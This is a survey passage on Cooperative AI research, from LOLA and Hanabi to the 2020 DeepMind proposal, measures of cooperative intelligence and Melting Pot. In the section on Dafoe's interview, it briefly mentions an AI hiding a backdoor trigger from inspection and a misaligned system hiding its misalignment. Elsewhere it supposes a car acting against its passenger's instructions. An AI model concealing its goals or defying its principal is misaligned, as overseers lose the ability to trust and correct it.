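The jam example that illustrated Shoham's point about teaching shows the effect. Let p be the probability that Ana's agent packs carefully and q the probability that Ben's orders a lot. Their expected payoffs are V₁ = 2 + 2q − p for Ana's agent and V₂ = 1 − p − q + 3pq for Ben's. V₁ falls by 1 per unit increase in p, so a naive learner packs quickly and both agents do worse than they could.

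For a LOLA agent, the extra term is 2 × 3 × η. The 2 is what Ana's agent gains per unit of q, and the 3 is how strongly careful packing pushes Ben's agent towards large orders. The total effect of raising p is therefore 6η − 1. If η is above one sixth, this is positive, so Ana's agent learns to pack carefully and both agents end up better off.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent lost 1 per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table gives the average payoff per round for different combinations of learners.

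| Agent's own method | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learning** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

Two naive learners almost always ended up defecting. In 50 training runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. An agent gets a higher return with LOLA than with naive learning whichever method the other agent uses, so a selfish designer choosing between the two would pick LOLA. A more elaborate version that anticipates a LOLA opponent did slightly worse against LOLA than LOLA did. These results are relevant to Shoham's normative question of which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, but only for the few rules tested. Foerster and colleagues expected that other methods might exploit LOLA. A LOLA agent takes advantage of a naive learner, losing 1.28 a round while the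 naive learner loses 1.54.

These results relied on exact calculations of long-run payoffs and access to the other agent's policy. The researchers also tried a harder test, the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took every coin they could. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its moves.

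Later work kept the idea of shaping another agent's learning but found faults in LOLA. *COLA* (2022) notes that LOLA agents can move away from stable outcomes where learning should stop. Two LOLA agents also model each other incorrectly, since each treats the other as a naive learner. COLA was designed to remove this inconsistency. Another variant, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) still credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can learn policies that are good for both. *LOQA* (2024) continued this work by modelling the opponent as a Q-learner.

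### Teammates who have never met

Agents that train together can develop habits that suit only each other. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein had challenged researchers to build agents that could work with unfamiliar teammates without coordinating in advance, a problem that became known as ad hoc teamwork. In his slides, Stone (2010) contrasts it with the usual case, where robots share protocols or a "locker room agreement", much as a sports team settles its tactics before a match.

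Early methods often assumed that a teammate belonged to one of several known types and used its past actions to estimate which one. According to *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024), other methods chose an action by comparing the current situation with past experience. Both approaches depend on the new teammate resembling something the agent already knows. Two studies in 2019 showed that deep learning could perform very badly without such prior knowledge, even when everyone shared a goal.

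### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed a cooperative card game as a test for AI. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or number and uses one of eight tokens, which players can recover by discarding. The team scores a point per card in the stacks, up to 25, but a third wrong play ends the game with a score of 0.

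Players have too few hints to describe every card fully, so good players infer why a teammate gave a hint. If Ana tells Ben only that one of his cards is red, he may reason that she probably wouldn't have mentioned it unless he could play it now. Ben can make this inference in his first game, without any prior agreement about what "red" means.

The researchers compared learning programs with programs that followed hand-written rules. In these tests, every player in a team used the same program. The table gives average scores.

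| Program | Method | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SmartBot** | Hand-written rules | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| **WTFWThat** | Hand-written rules | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| **Rainbow** | Learning, 100 million turns | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| **ACHA** | Learning, 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| **BAD** | Learning, with explicit tracking of shared beliefs | 23.92 | Not tested |

Learned agents played Hanabi fairly well with two players, but with five they fell well behind the best hand-coded programs. The larger problem appeared when Bard and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs. Agents that scored at least 20 with their own copies did far worse together, and some scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner. One agent had learned to use colour hints to mean that the fourth card could be discarded, while another used them to show which card to play.

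The scoring makes the collapse look more extreme, because a team that plays many cards correctly still gets 0 after a third mistake. The agents also had no chance to adapt. Bard and colleagues recommended letting an agent first watch ten of its new teammates' games, but the programs they tested could not use them. The experiment therefore shows that the agents' habits were incompatible, but it does not rule out that a learner could adjust to an unfamiliar teammate.

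In 2020, Foerster and other researchers proposed a partial remedy called other-play. It relabels the colours at random during training, so partners can't settle on a rule that works only for red. This made separately trained agents more compatible, but it helps only with arbitrary choices the designer can identify in advance.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested whether agents trained with copies of themselves could cooperate with people. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a reward of 20. In some of the five kitchens the cooks easily got in each other's way, and in others they had to divide the work.

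The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play, and the second trained with a small population of other agents. For the third, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate the players, and had the agent practise with this imitation. They then tested all three in simulation with a second imitation based on different recordings. The first two kinds did very well when paired with copies of themselves but much worse with this imitation.

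Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with imitations of people did better than both other agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant. In some cases it also did better with a person than two people did together.

The self-play agents were rigid. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone moving in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people who went the other way until those people gave in. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for someone to empty it while their human partner was filling the bottom one. People often learned to work around these habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation.

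The evidence has some weaknesses. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, including ones in which people did nothing or deliberately obstructed the agent. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), though the advantage over population training remained. They also acknowledged that practising with an imitation might help because its moves are more varied, rather than because they resemble a person's.

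Later studies gave some support to training with varied partners, provided the partners differed in their preferences or conventions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied pool of partners that all made onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it. The researchers concluded that the pool should include partners with different preferences, even ones that earn less reward. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, which had trained with partners following different conventions, scored higher than the average for people playing with an expert human. By 2025, researchers were also trying to make agents adapt during play. In the human study for *CooT* (2025), each participant played with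 seven agents in each of three kitchens.

Language models can communicate without a special code, but they do not always establish what their words refer to. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models small mazes to solve. Most did worse when two copies each had half the map and had to agree on a route than when one copy had both halves. In one case, a copy gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. In Hanabi, by contrast, copies did well because they had trained together, whereas copies of a language model may share the same abilities without having agreed on a convention.

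### Strangers with different interests

Each of the four studies from 2017 to 2019 left out part of what an agent would need to deal with other people's agents. Leibo's and Foerster's agents had mixed motives but learned alongside each other over many games. LOLA also faced other learning methods in a tournament, but each pairing lasted 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. The Hanabi and Overcooked agents met unfamiliar partners but shared a single score with them, so they had no reason to deceive or exploit them.

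Ana's and Ben's scheduling assistants would face both difficulties if different companies had built them. They might have only a few messages to understand each other, agree on a time and decide how much to trust each other's claims. None of the four studies trained or tested an agent for that situation.

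## The 2020 proposal for a field of Cooperative AI

While researchers were publishing studies of apple-gathering games, Hanabi and Overcooked, a group at DeepMind and the University of Oxford was drafting a proposal to make cooperation its own field of AI research.

### From a draft to a workshop

Dafoe and colleagues finished their first draft in August 2019. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, including Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, who had studied social dilemmas between learning agents, and Kate Larson, who also worked at the University of Waterloo. The eighth, Allan Dafoe, was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The group described itself as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning, so it wanted training environments where agents need cooperative skills to succeed and can learn them, and where researchers can measure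 those skills.

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, hosted an online workshop on the subject on December 12, 2020. The current version of the paper is dated December 15. According to the workshop's programme, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), Sarit Kraus and Peter Stone gave talks, and Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Wooldridge joined a panel. All four had worked on multi-agent systems since the 1990s or earlier. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who studies the causes of war, spoke about the difference between playing a game and designing one. The call for papers included negotiation, team formation, and trust and reputation, which multi-agent researchers had long studied but which were less familiar to a machine-learning audience.

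In 2021 Dafoe and others repeated the case in a short *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. The comment divides the subject into cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people who use AI to help them, for example by translating. Rohin Shah, who also worked at DeepMind, summarised it in his Alignment Newsletter and added his personal view. He found it plausible but not obvious that multi-agent reinforcement learning was the best way to make AI systems cooperate with each other. He suggested it might be better to train a large language model and then adjust it using human judgements, which is closer to how developers later built many agents.

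### Three other agendas of 2020

Other researchers reached similar subjects that year for different reasons. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. His agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), draws on Fearon's work. Wars are costly, so rational opponents should prefer a settlement to fighting. Fearon gave three reasons why they may fail to reach one:

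- They cannot commit to keeping it.
- They have private information about their strength, and a reason to misrepresent it.
- They cannot divide what they are fighting over.

Clifton uses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell to argue that the last reason matters less. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100. They agree that country A would win a war 60% of the time, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to B. If they let a trusted simulator pick the winner with the same odds, that is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Each is 20 better off than in a war, without dividing the territory.

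However, the loser has to accept the result. If B loses the draw, giving up the territory is worth 0 to B, while fighting is still worth 20. The countries therefore need a way to commit to the result beforehand. Clifton considers commitment problems and private information the more plausible causes of conflict.

Clifton thought AI agents that can inspect each other's workings might be able to make more credible promises, but also more credible threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this at once, they crash. Clifton worried that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might race to make commitments of this kind.

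*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) was concerned with human extinction. It examined 29 research directions and sorted them by the number of people delegating work and the number of AI systems they delegated it to. Most technical research on AI safety had concerned one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argued that a powerful system would not stay in that arrangement for long, because outsiders would want a share of control, its creators might disagree about how to use it and could make money by selling copies, and rivals would try to build their own.

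Critch and Krueger did not claim to know whether people would manage this without new technical methods. The Montreal Protocol gives some reason for optimism, because governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But on May 6, 2010, rival firms' trading programs helped cause a sudden stock market crash. Critch and Krueger thought it wise to study the technical problems before anyone urgently needed the answers.

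Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (2020) for American policymakers on behalf of the Computing Community Consortium. The paper is mostly about AI systems that work with people. They wanted these systems to understand human preferences, work in teams and earn trust over time, and they asked for a federally funded research programme.

Dafoe and colleagues mention the last two of these texts as related work. Their motive was broader, since they were interested in ordinary gains from cooperation as well as avoiding disasters.

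### Why a new field, and why then

Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation problems occur at every scale, from merging on a motorway to preventing nuclear war. One of their two main examples is preparing for pandemics. Countries would all gain from sharing data on outbreaks and pooling medical supplies, but each may be reluctant to report an outbreak or may keep its supplies for itself in a crisis. Dafoe and colleagues admit that Cooperative AI would not start with problems this large, but they use the example to show how valuable better cooperation might eventually be.

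"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also argued that AI researchers had concentrated on making individual systems more intelligent and had neglected the ability of groups to solve shared problems. Progress in multi-agent systems had been slow in some areas because the problems were so complex, but the paper argued that recent advances in processing language, images and experience made it a good time to try again.

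The proposal's last argument concerns timing. Cooperation often depends on vocabularies, norms and protocols that people established long ago. If companies deploy many AI systems with poor conventions, those conventions may be hard to replace, just as it would be hard for a country to switch the side of the road people drive on. The proposal therefore calls for early systems to be compatible with later improvements.

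This is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence of how quickly AI conventions become hard to change. The agent languages of the 1990s are a mixed precedent. FIPA had a standard by 2002, but most developers made little use of the formal meanings it defined, so an early convention can also fail to take hold.

### What a self-driving car would need

The other main example is a self-driving car in traffic, which Dafoe and colleagues use to introduce four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

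The car has to judge whether a pedestrian hurrying along with a phone has noticed it. It may also need to tell the cars behind it that it has stopped because someone ahead is about to leave a parking space. Two cars from different manufacturers need a shared way to communicate if they are to drive close together in a convoy.

Even cars that understand each other perfectly may not cooperate. Suppose Ana's car is waiting for a parking space and blocking Ben's. It would let Ben's car pass only if Ben's car could credibly promise not to take the space. Other problems involve too many cars for such deals. A city might reduce traffic jams by charging drivers for using busy roads, and AI could help calculate the charges.

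### Four ways to sort the problems

Dafoe and colleagues sort cooperation problems along four dimensions. One is how much the agents' interests agree, from pure common interest to pure conflict.

Cooperation also depends on who is cooperating. People, machines and organisations behave differently, so a method that works for one group may fail for another. Machines can exchange more information than people, but they may find strange solutions that their designers did not want. Some self-driving cars did well among other self-driving cars but struggled with assertive human drivers, whose behaviour can be as subtle as inching forward at a junction.

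The third dimension is whose welfare the researcher wants to improve. From the individual perspective, an engineer tries to make Ana's car better at merging, for Ana's benefit. From the planner's perspective, a road authority tries to improve traffic for everyone, perhaps by changing the rules. The perspectives overlap, because a planner must predict how individual drivers will respond, and a good negotiator may need to consider what would benefit the whole group. But the two perspectives tend to need different methods. An engineer usually looks for one agent's best action given how others will react, while a planner studies the patterns that emerge when many agents react to each other.

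The last dimension is scope, or how the field relates to its neighbours. The proposal includes research on agents, on tools that help people cooperate, and on the rules of institutions. It distinguishes the field most carefully from AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what people intend.

### Vertical and horizontal problems

Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a vertical problem, in which a machine is supposed to serve a person whose preferences take priority. An assistant that books meetings its user doesn't want is an example. They place horizontal problems, which involve several principals whose preferences all count, at the heart of Cooperative AI. For example, two people's assistants may each serve their user faithfully but be unable to agree on a meeting time.

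Alignment researchers try to change a machine's preferences to match a person's, whereas Cooperative AI takes the agents' basic preferences as given and looks for ways to make the agents better off. Once alignment succeeds, a person and their machine have purely common interests, which is an extreme case among cooperation problems. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argued that alignment researchers therefore paid too little attention to bargaining, trust, commitment and credible communication.

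*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) expresses this distinction mathematically. In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway alone and 2 for taking the coast road alone. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces these payoffs to 3 and 0. Ana's payoff comes first.

| | Ben's car takes the motorway | Ben's car takes the coast road |
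|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Ana's car takes the coast road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each car has exactly the same payoffs as its passenger. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the coast road, each passenger would average 4. Each car is perfectly aligned with its passenger, but both passengers get less than they could because nothing makes the cars take turns.

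Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games between two agents with two options each, the only equilibrium leaves the principals arbitrarily far below the best result, even though each agent shares its principal's preferences and plays a best response. This supports the view that alignment alone is not enough, but the proof does not show how common such games are.

### Where the line blurs

The two kinds of problem are hard to separate in practice. Suppose Ben actually loves the coast, so the coast road is worth 6 to him and the motorway 2. A faithful car takes him along the coast, Ana has the motorway to herself, and both get 6 without negotiating. If Ben's car wrongly assumes that he wants speed, it joins Ana's on the motorway, and the resulting traffic jam looks like a failure of cooperation even though its cause is the vertical problem between Ben and his car.

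Better alignment can also reduce joint welfare. In the original table, if Ben's car took the coast road against his instructions, he would get 2 instead of 3, but Ana would get 6 instead of 3, raising their total from 6 to 8. Ben would have good reason to complain, and would probably switch to a car that followed his instructions.

Some situations are both vertical and horizontal. Sourbut and colleagues assume that each principal has one agent and leaves every decision to it. Critch and Krueger also consider several people sharing one system. For example, an assistant shared by a family cannot be aligned with the whole family until somebody decides how to weigh the parents' wishes against the children's.

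Engineers also can't always take preferences as given. Bertino and colleagues describe someone who plans to go to the gym tomorrow but eats a candy bar today. An assistant that learns only from behaviour would infer that its user prefers candy. Somebody would have to decide which preference the assistant should represent before it could bargain with another assistant over where to have lunch. The 2020 workshop's statement of aims includes the question of how machines can learn human preferences, although the paper leaves most of alignment outside the field.

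Gillian Hadfield, one of the workshop's organisers, later questioned the usual idea of alignment as collecting people's preferences from their choices or from written documents and building them into a model. In *Alignment is social*, she criticises this idea because she thinks it is inaccurate even as an account of how people become aligned. Other researchers count Cooperative AI as part of alignment research. *AI Alignment* (2023), a large survey, does so on the grounds that uncooperative AI systems can be collectively harmful.

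The distinction is still useful for deciding what to study, because learning Ben's taste in roads takes different methods from getting two cars to take turns. It is less useful for explaining a particular traffic jam, where both problems may be present.

### A new name for old research?

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they were renaming multi-agent research. They answered that Cooperative AI shifts the emphasis from games of pure conflict to social dilemmas, and aims for theories that biologists, economists and political scientists can also use. They also wanted a name that expressed a social purpose, which "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" do not.

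The change of emphasis was new mainly to machine learning. Rosenschein and Genesereth had studied agents with conflicting goals in 1985, and Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus with arguing in 1997 for research on mixed motives. By their citation count, multi-agent research outside machine learning already gave little attention to pure conflict. The complaint is therefore mostly right about the subject matter, but the proposal also brought together people from different fields. At the workshop, people who had studied negotiation for decades joined machine-learning researchers, a political scientist and a legal scholar.

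### How wide the field should be

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also concedes that its scope might seem too wide, since it runs from robot teamwork to translation software. It argues against judging a field by which other fields contain it. For example, calling biology applied chemistry is not very meaningful. The paper describes a field as a bet that certain conversations will be productive and would not otherwise happen.

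At the same time, they wanted the field to have a precise scope, because otherwise "Cooperative AI" might mean anything good AI could do. They defined the field by the problem of improving joint welfare, which they considered fairly unambiguous for a given situation and set of agents.

Joint welfare is hard to define. In the two-road example, sending one car along the coast raises the total payoff from 6 to 8, but its passenger loses 1 unless the other passenger compensates them. Researchers who add up payoffs would call this an improvement even without compensation, but those who require that nobody lose would not. Deciding which agents to include can be just as hard. Two shops that agree to raise their prices improve their joint welfare at their customers' expense. Dafoe and colleagues discuss such harms, but their definition does not specify whose welfare should count.

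Two points support including tools for people in the field. Shah thought helping people cooperate had the most room for improvement of the three areas in the *Nature* comment. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe cited Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which uses language models to summarise people's political views and write a statement they can all support. He said it wrote better statements than people hired to do the same task. This suggests such tools can work, though it does not show that building them required a new field.

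### Would aligned AI cooperate anyway?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, was not convinced at first that cooperation needed special attention. He reasoned that companies want agents that do their jobs well, which often requires cooperation. He also thought a very capable system might work out for itself how to avoid conflict, as thoughtful people do.

Dafoe agreed that AI systems would probably acquire some cooperative skill this way. He argued that early research could still give them more of it by the time they became powerful, and compared this to the case for working early on alignment. This claim is more modest than saying that nobody would otherwise solve these problems. The case then depends on how much time the research saves, which is hard to measure.

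Wiblin also pointed out that language models already seem friendly. Dafoe answered that being nice is different from being skilled at cooperation. Someone who uses an AI agent to sell a house wants it to be loyal and still able to find a deal both sides prefer to no deal, not to offer a discount out of kindness. Language models had mostly dealt with one user at a time, so their friendliness was little evidence of how they would bargain.

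Dafoe calls a bolder version of Wiblin's argument the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. According to the hypothesis, such systems would cooperate so well that they could solve even global problems, so researchers would only have to make them safe and aligned. One might expect this because AI systems can exchange enormous amounts of information, and because one can test a copy of an agent to see how the agent will behave.

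Dafoe also gave reasons for doubt. People can often guess what others want because they have similar bodies and cultures, but AI systems might have much stranger goals. Most people would refuse a bet that could either double or destroy their company, but an AI system might accept it. An agent may not let its opponent inspect its workings. Even if it does, inspection and testing could both miss a trigger that its designer had hidden to make it behave completely differently.

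Past behaviour can be misleading even without deception. In an example by Clifton that Shah summarises, one agent proposes how to split $10, and a second accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. The second agent has always rejected offers below $4. It might be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it might have committed to refusing unfair ones. Both explanations fit its past behaviour. In a final round, the first agent may offer $1, expecting the second to accept because its reputation no longer matters. If the second agent has committed to refusing unfair offers, it rejects this one and both get nothing, even if both are loyal to their principals.

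Designers could also make agents that do not bargain as people do. Vincent Conitzer, another organiser of the 2020 workshop, argued in the seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2022) that such agents might avoid some of the traps of game theory in new ways. He warned that researchers could then rely less on many of their intuitions about games and decisions.

Dafoe has gone further and suggested that good outcomes might not require fully solving alignment. If people knew the limits within which their AI systems were reliable, and all countries cooperated, they could agree to stay within those limits. But he acknowledged in the same interview that a misaligned system might hide its misalignment, in which case even governments that cooperated perfectly could make the wrong decision.

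## Defining and measuring the ability to cooperate

Researchers who want machines to cooperate better need to know what the ability to cooperate consists of and how to compare machines on it. The 2020 proposal's four capabilities (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) are a starting point. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate each with a small game in which players who lack it may do worse than they could.

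### Four capabilities and four games

An agent has understanding if it properly accounts for the consequences of its actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. A strategy that evolution or training has adapted to other players also counts as understanding, even if the agent doesn't reason consciously.

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Ana is happy with either as long as Ben works on it too, while Ben prefers C whatever she does. Dafoe and colleagues call this a one-sided assurance game.

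| | Ben chooses C | Ben chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Ana chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability Ana assigns to Ben choosing C. Choosing C is then worth p − 0.1(1 − p) = 1.1p − 0.1 to her, and choosing D is worth 1 − p. C is better for her if 2.1p > 1.1, or p is above about 0.52. If Ana knows nothing about Ben's tastes and assumes he is equally likely to choose C or D, she chooses D. Ben chooses C, so she gets 0 and he gets 0.5, when they could have had 1 each. If she knows his payoffs, she can see that C is always better for him, so she chooses C too.

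In the Stag Hunt, two players who know all the payoffs can still fail to cooperate. Suppose Ana and Ben can catch a stag only together. Each gets 1 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, so Ana has to guess which one Ben expects. If he hunts the stag with probability p, her expected payoff from hunting it too is p − 1.2(1 − p) = 2.2p − 1.2. This is above 0 only if p is above about 0.55, so at even odds she hunts a hare.

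Communication can solve this. If Ana says "stag" and Ben believes her, his best choice is to hunt the stag, which gives her a reason to hunt it too. He can believe her because she would gain nothing by lying if she planned to hunt hare. In Leibo and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, however, a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts the stag, so a player would say "stag" whatever it planned to do.

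In Chicken, the drivers' interests clash more sharply, and each may ignore what the other says. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Ana can visibly commit to driving straight, for example by throwing out her steering wheel. Ben then gets 0.5 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves.

Ana's commitment may leave Ben worse off. Without commitments, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time. They crash a quarter of the time and average 0.75 each. Ana's commitment raises their total from 1.5 to 2 but lowers Ben's payoff from 0.75 to 0.5.

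A conditional commitment can benefit both sides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Ana's scheduling assistant can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Ben's does. Ben's assistant then gets a payoff of 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so both cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues list several ways to make a commitment believable, including contracts, physical constraints and a reputation that the agent would lose by breaking its word.

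Institutions are rules, norms and conventions that shape behaviour, and they can change the game. In the assistants' Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always yields 0.5 more than cooperating, a fine of more than 0.5 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. With a fine of 0.6, defecting against a cooperator yields 0.9, while cooperating yields 1. Defecting against a defector yields −0.6, while cooperating yields −0.5. Both assistants then cooperate and nobody pays the fine, provided that somebody could detect cheating and collect the fine. James Fearon conjectured that designing such rules is a harder and more important problem than playing a given game well.

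Course slides from the University of Waterloo (2025), where one of the proposal's authors teaches, describe institutions as social infrastructure that reinforces the other three capabilities. Institutions therefore belong to a group, unlike understanding, which is a skill of one agent. Testing a single agent can show whether it follows or proposes good rules, but not whether its group has them.

More skill does not always bring more cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, for example, backward induction leads players to defect from the first round only if they know enough about each other's knowledge. In some experiments, people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly.

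### What counts as cooperative intelligence

Dafoe and colleagues used the phrase "cooperative intelligence" without defining it exactly. They contrasted a narrow kind, which solves a few types of problem and fails when conditions change, with a general kind, which people have used on problems ranging from personal disputes to arms control. They used a related term, "social intelligence", to refer to groups rather than single agents.

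The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, describes cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations. It adds that researchers have yet to define these skills fully. The description is nearly circular because it depends on what counts as cooperation.

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), who organised a 2023 contest, give a more precise definition in *Melting Pot Contest*. They define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. They modelled this on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier definition of machine intelligence. An agent that gives everything away does badly by this definition because it fails at its own goals, and one that succeeds by robbing others does badly because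 it doesn't promote social welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) uses almost the same wording.

The organisers also wrote a formula for the contest. In simplified form, it is

CI = sum over scenarios S of P(S) × R(S),

where P(S) is the weight of a test scenario and R(S) is the average reward of the agents under test in that scenario. Social welfare, which they define as the total reward of all players, does not appear in it. They tried to cover it by using only scenarios where an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare. But an agent may be able to do both and still earn more by doing only the first.

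Suppose two agents under test share a field with a stranger. If all three share it fairly, each earns 4. If the two drive the stranger out, they earn 5 each and the stranger earns nothing. The total falls from 12 to 10, but each tested agent's score rises from 4 to 5.

The table compares what each account counts as success.

| Account | Whose welfare | Which partners | Which environments |
|---|---|---|---|
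| **2020 proposal** | All the cooperating agents | People, machines and organisations | From road traffic to arms control |
| **Foundation's general description** | Not specified, though its mission refers to "the benefit of all" | People, machines and organisations | Not specified |
| **Contest definition** | The agent's own, and everyone's in the game | A wide range | A wide range |
| **Contest formula** | Only the agents under test | Programs chosen by the organisers | Four game worlds |

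"Everyone's welfare" can be measured in more than one way. Suppose one outcome gives two players 7 and 2, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher total (9 against 8), but the second has the higher product (16 against 14) and is better for the worse-off player. Trivedi and colleagues chose the total for simplicity and did not claim it was the best measure.

### A game theory for machines

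These definitions include little about what makes machines different from other players. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that cooperation between advanced AI systems requires new work on the foundations of game theory.

The starting example has two agents that each provide half of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, and people care only about the service's quality. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one or plus 2 if the halves are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but one of them can get 10 by dropping to 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and this continues until both choose 0. Each then gets 2, and neither can gain by improving its half alone.

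A bonus of 4 is fairly large on a scale of 7, but the same thing happens with more quality levels, so the bonus can be as small a part of the scale as one likes. Agents that want almost exactly what people want can therefore still produce the worst possible service.

Machines may be able to escape such traps in ways that people cannot. Suppose the two scheduling assistants in the Prisoner's Dilemma can read each other's programs. Each could be written to cooperate if the other's program is identical to its own and to defect otherwise. This is an equilibrium, because a company that submitted a different program would face defection, but cooperation fails if the two companies' programs differ even slightly.

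Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. It cooperates with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its decision. If both assistants use it, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each step has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 100 steps on average. It always ends with a decision to cooperate, which every earlier step copies. A program that always defects against it gets 1.5 one time in a hundred, or 0.015 on average, but would get 1 by cooperating.

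An agent may also meet a copy of itself. It might reason that it should cooperate because its copy would then probably cooperate too. This is a good reason to cooperate under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, since one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and their work gives engineers little guidance on how to build either kind of agent.

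Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that the results on readable programs treat the designers as the players and leave open how an agent could learn to behave this way. In experiments, agents that use standard learning methods tend to end up defecting even when they can read each other's programs. The approach also requires owners who are willing to reveal their agents' code. Still, it matters for measurement because a test in which agents see only each other's moves cannot show whether they could cooperate by reading each other's programs.

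### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games, tests how well agents get on with agents they haven't encountered before. Joel Leibo and others presented it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) with about 85 test scenarios, and it later grew to more than 250.

A scenario combines a substrate with a background population of bots. The substrate is the game's physical world, including its map, objects and rules. Researchers train the agents under test, called the focal population, in the substrate, and then place some of them among the bots, which they have never met. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the name "Melting Pot" compares this mixing to people from many cultures immigrating to the same place.

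In Clean Up, for example, seven players collect apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather leave it to the others. A group could divide the work by training some agents only to clean and others only to collect apples. But the researchers do not say in advance how many agents they will pick for a scenario, and they might pick only collectors, so training every agent to do some of both is safer.

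In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority and have to accommodate a few unfamiliar agents. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the conventions of the unfamiliar agents. A population needs to do well in both modes to get a high score.

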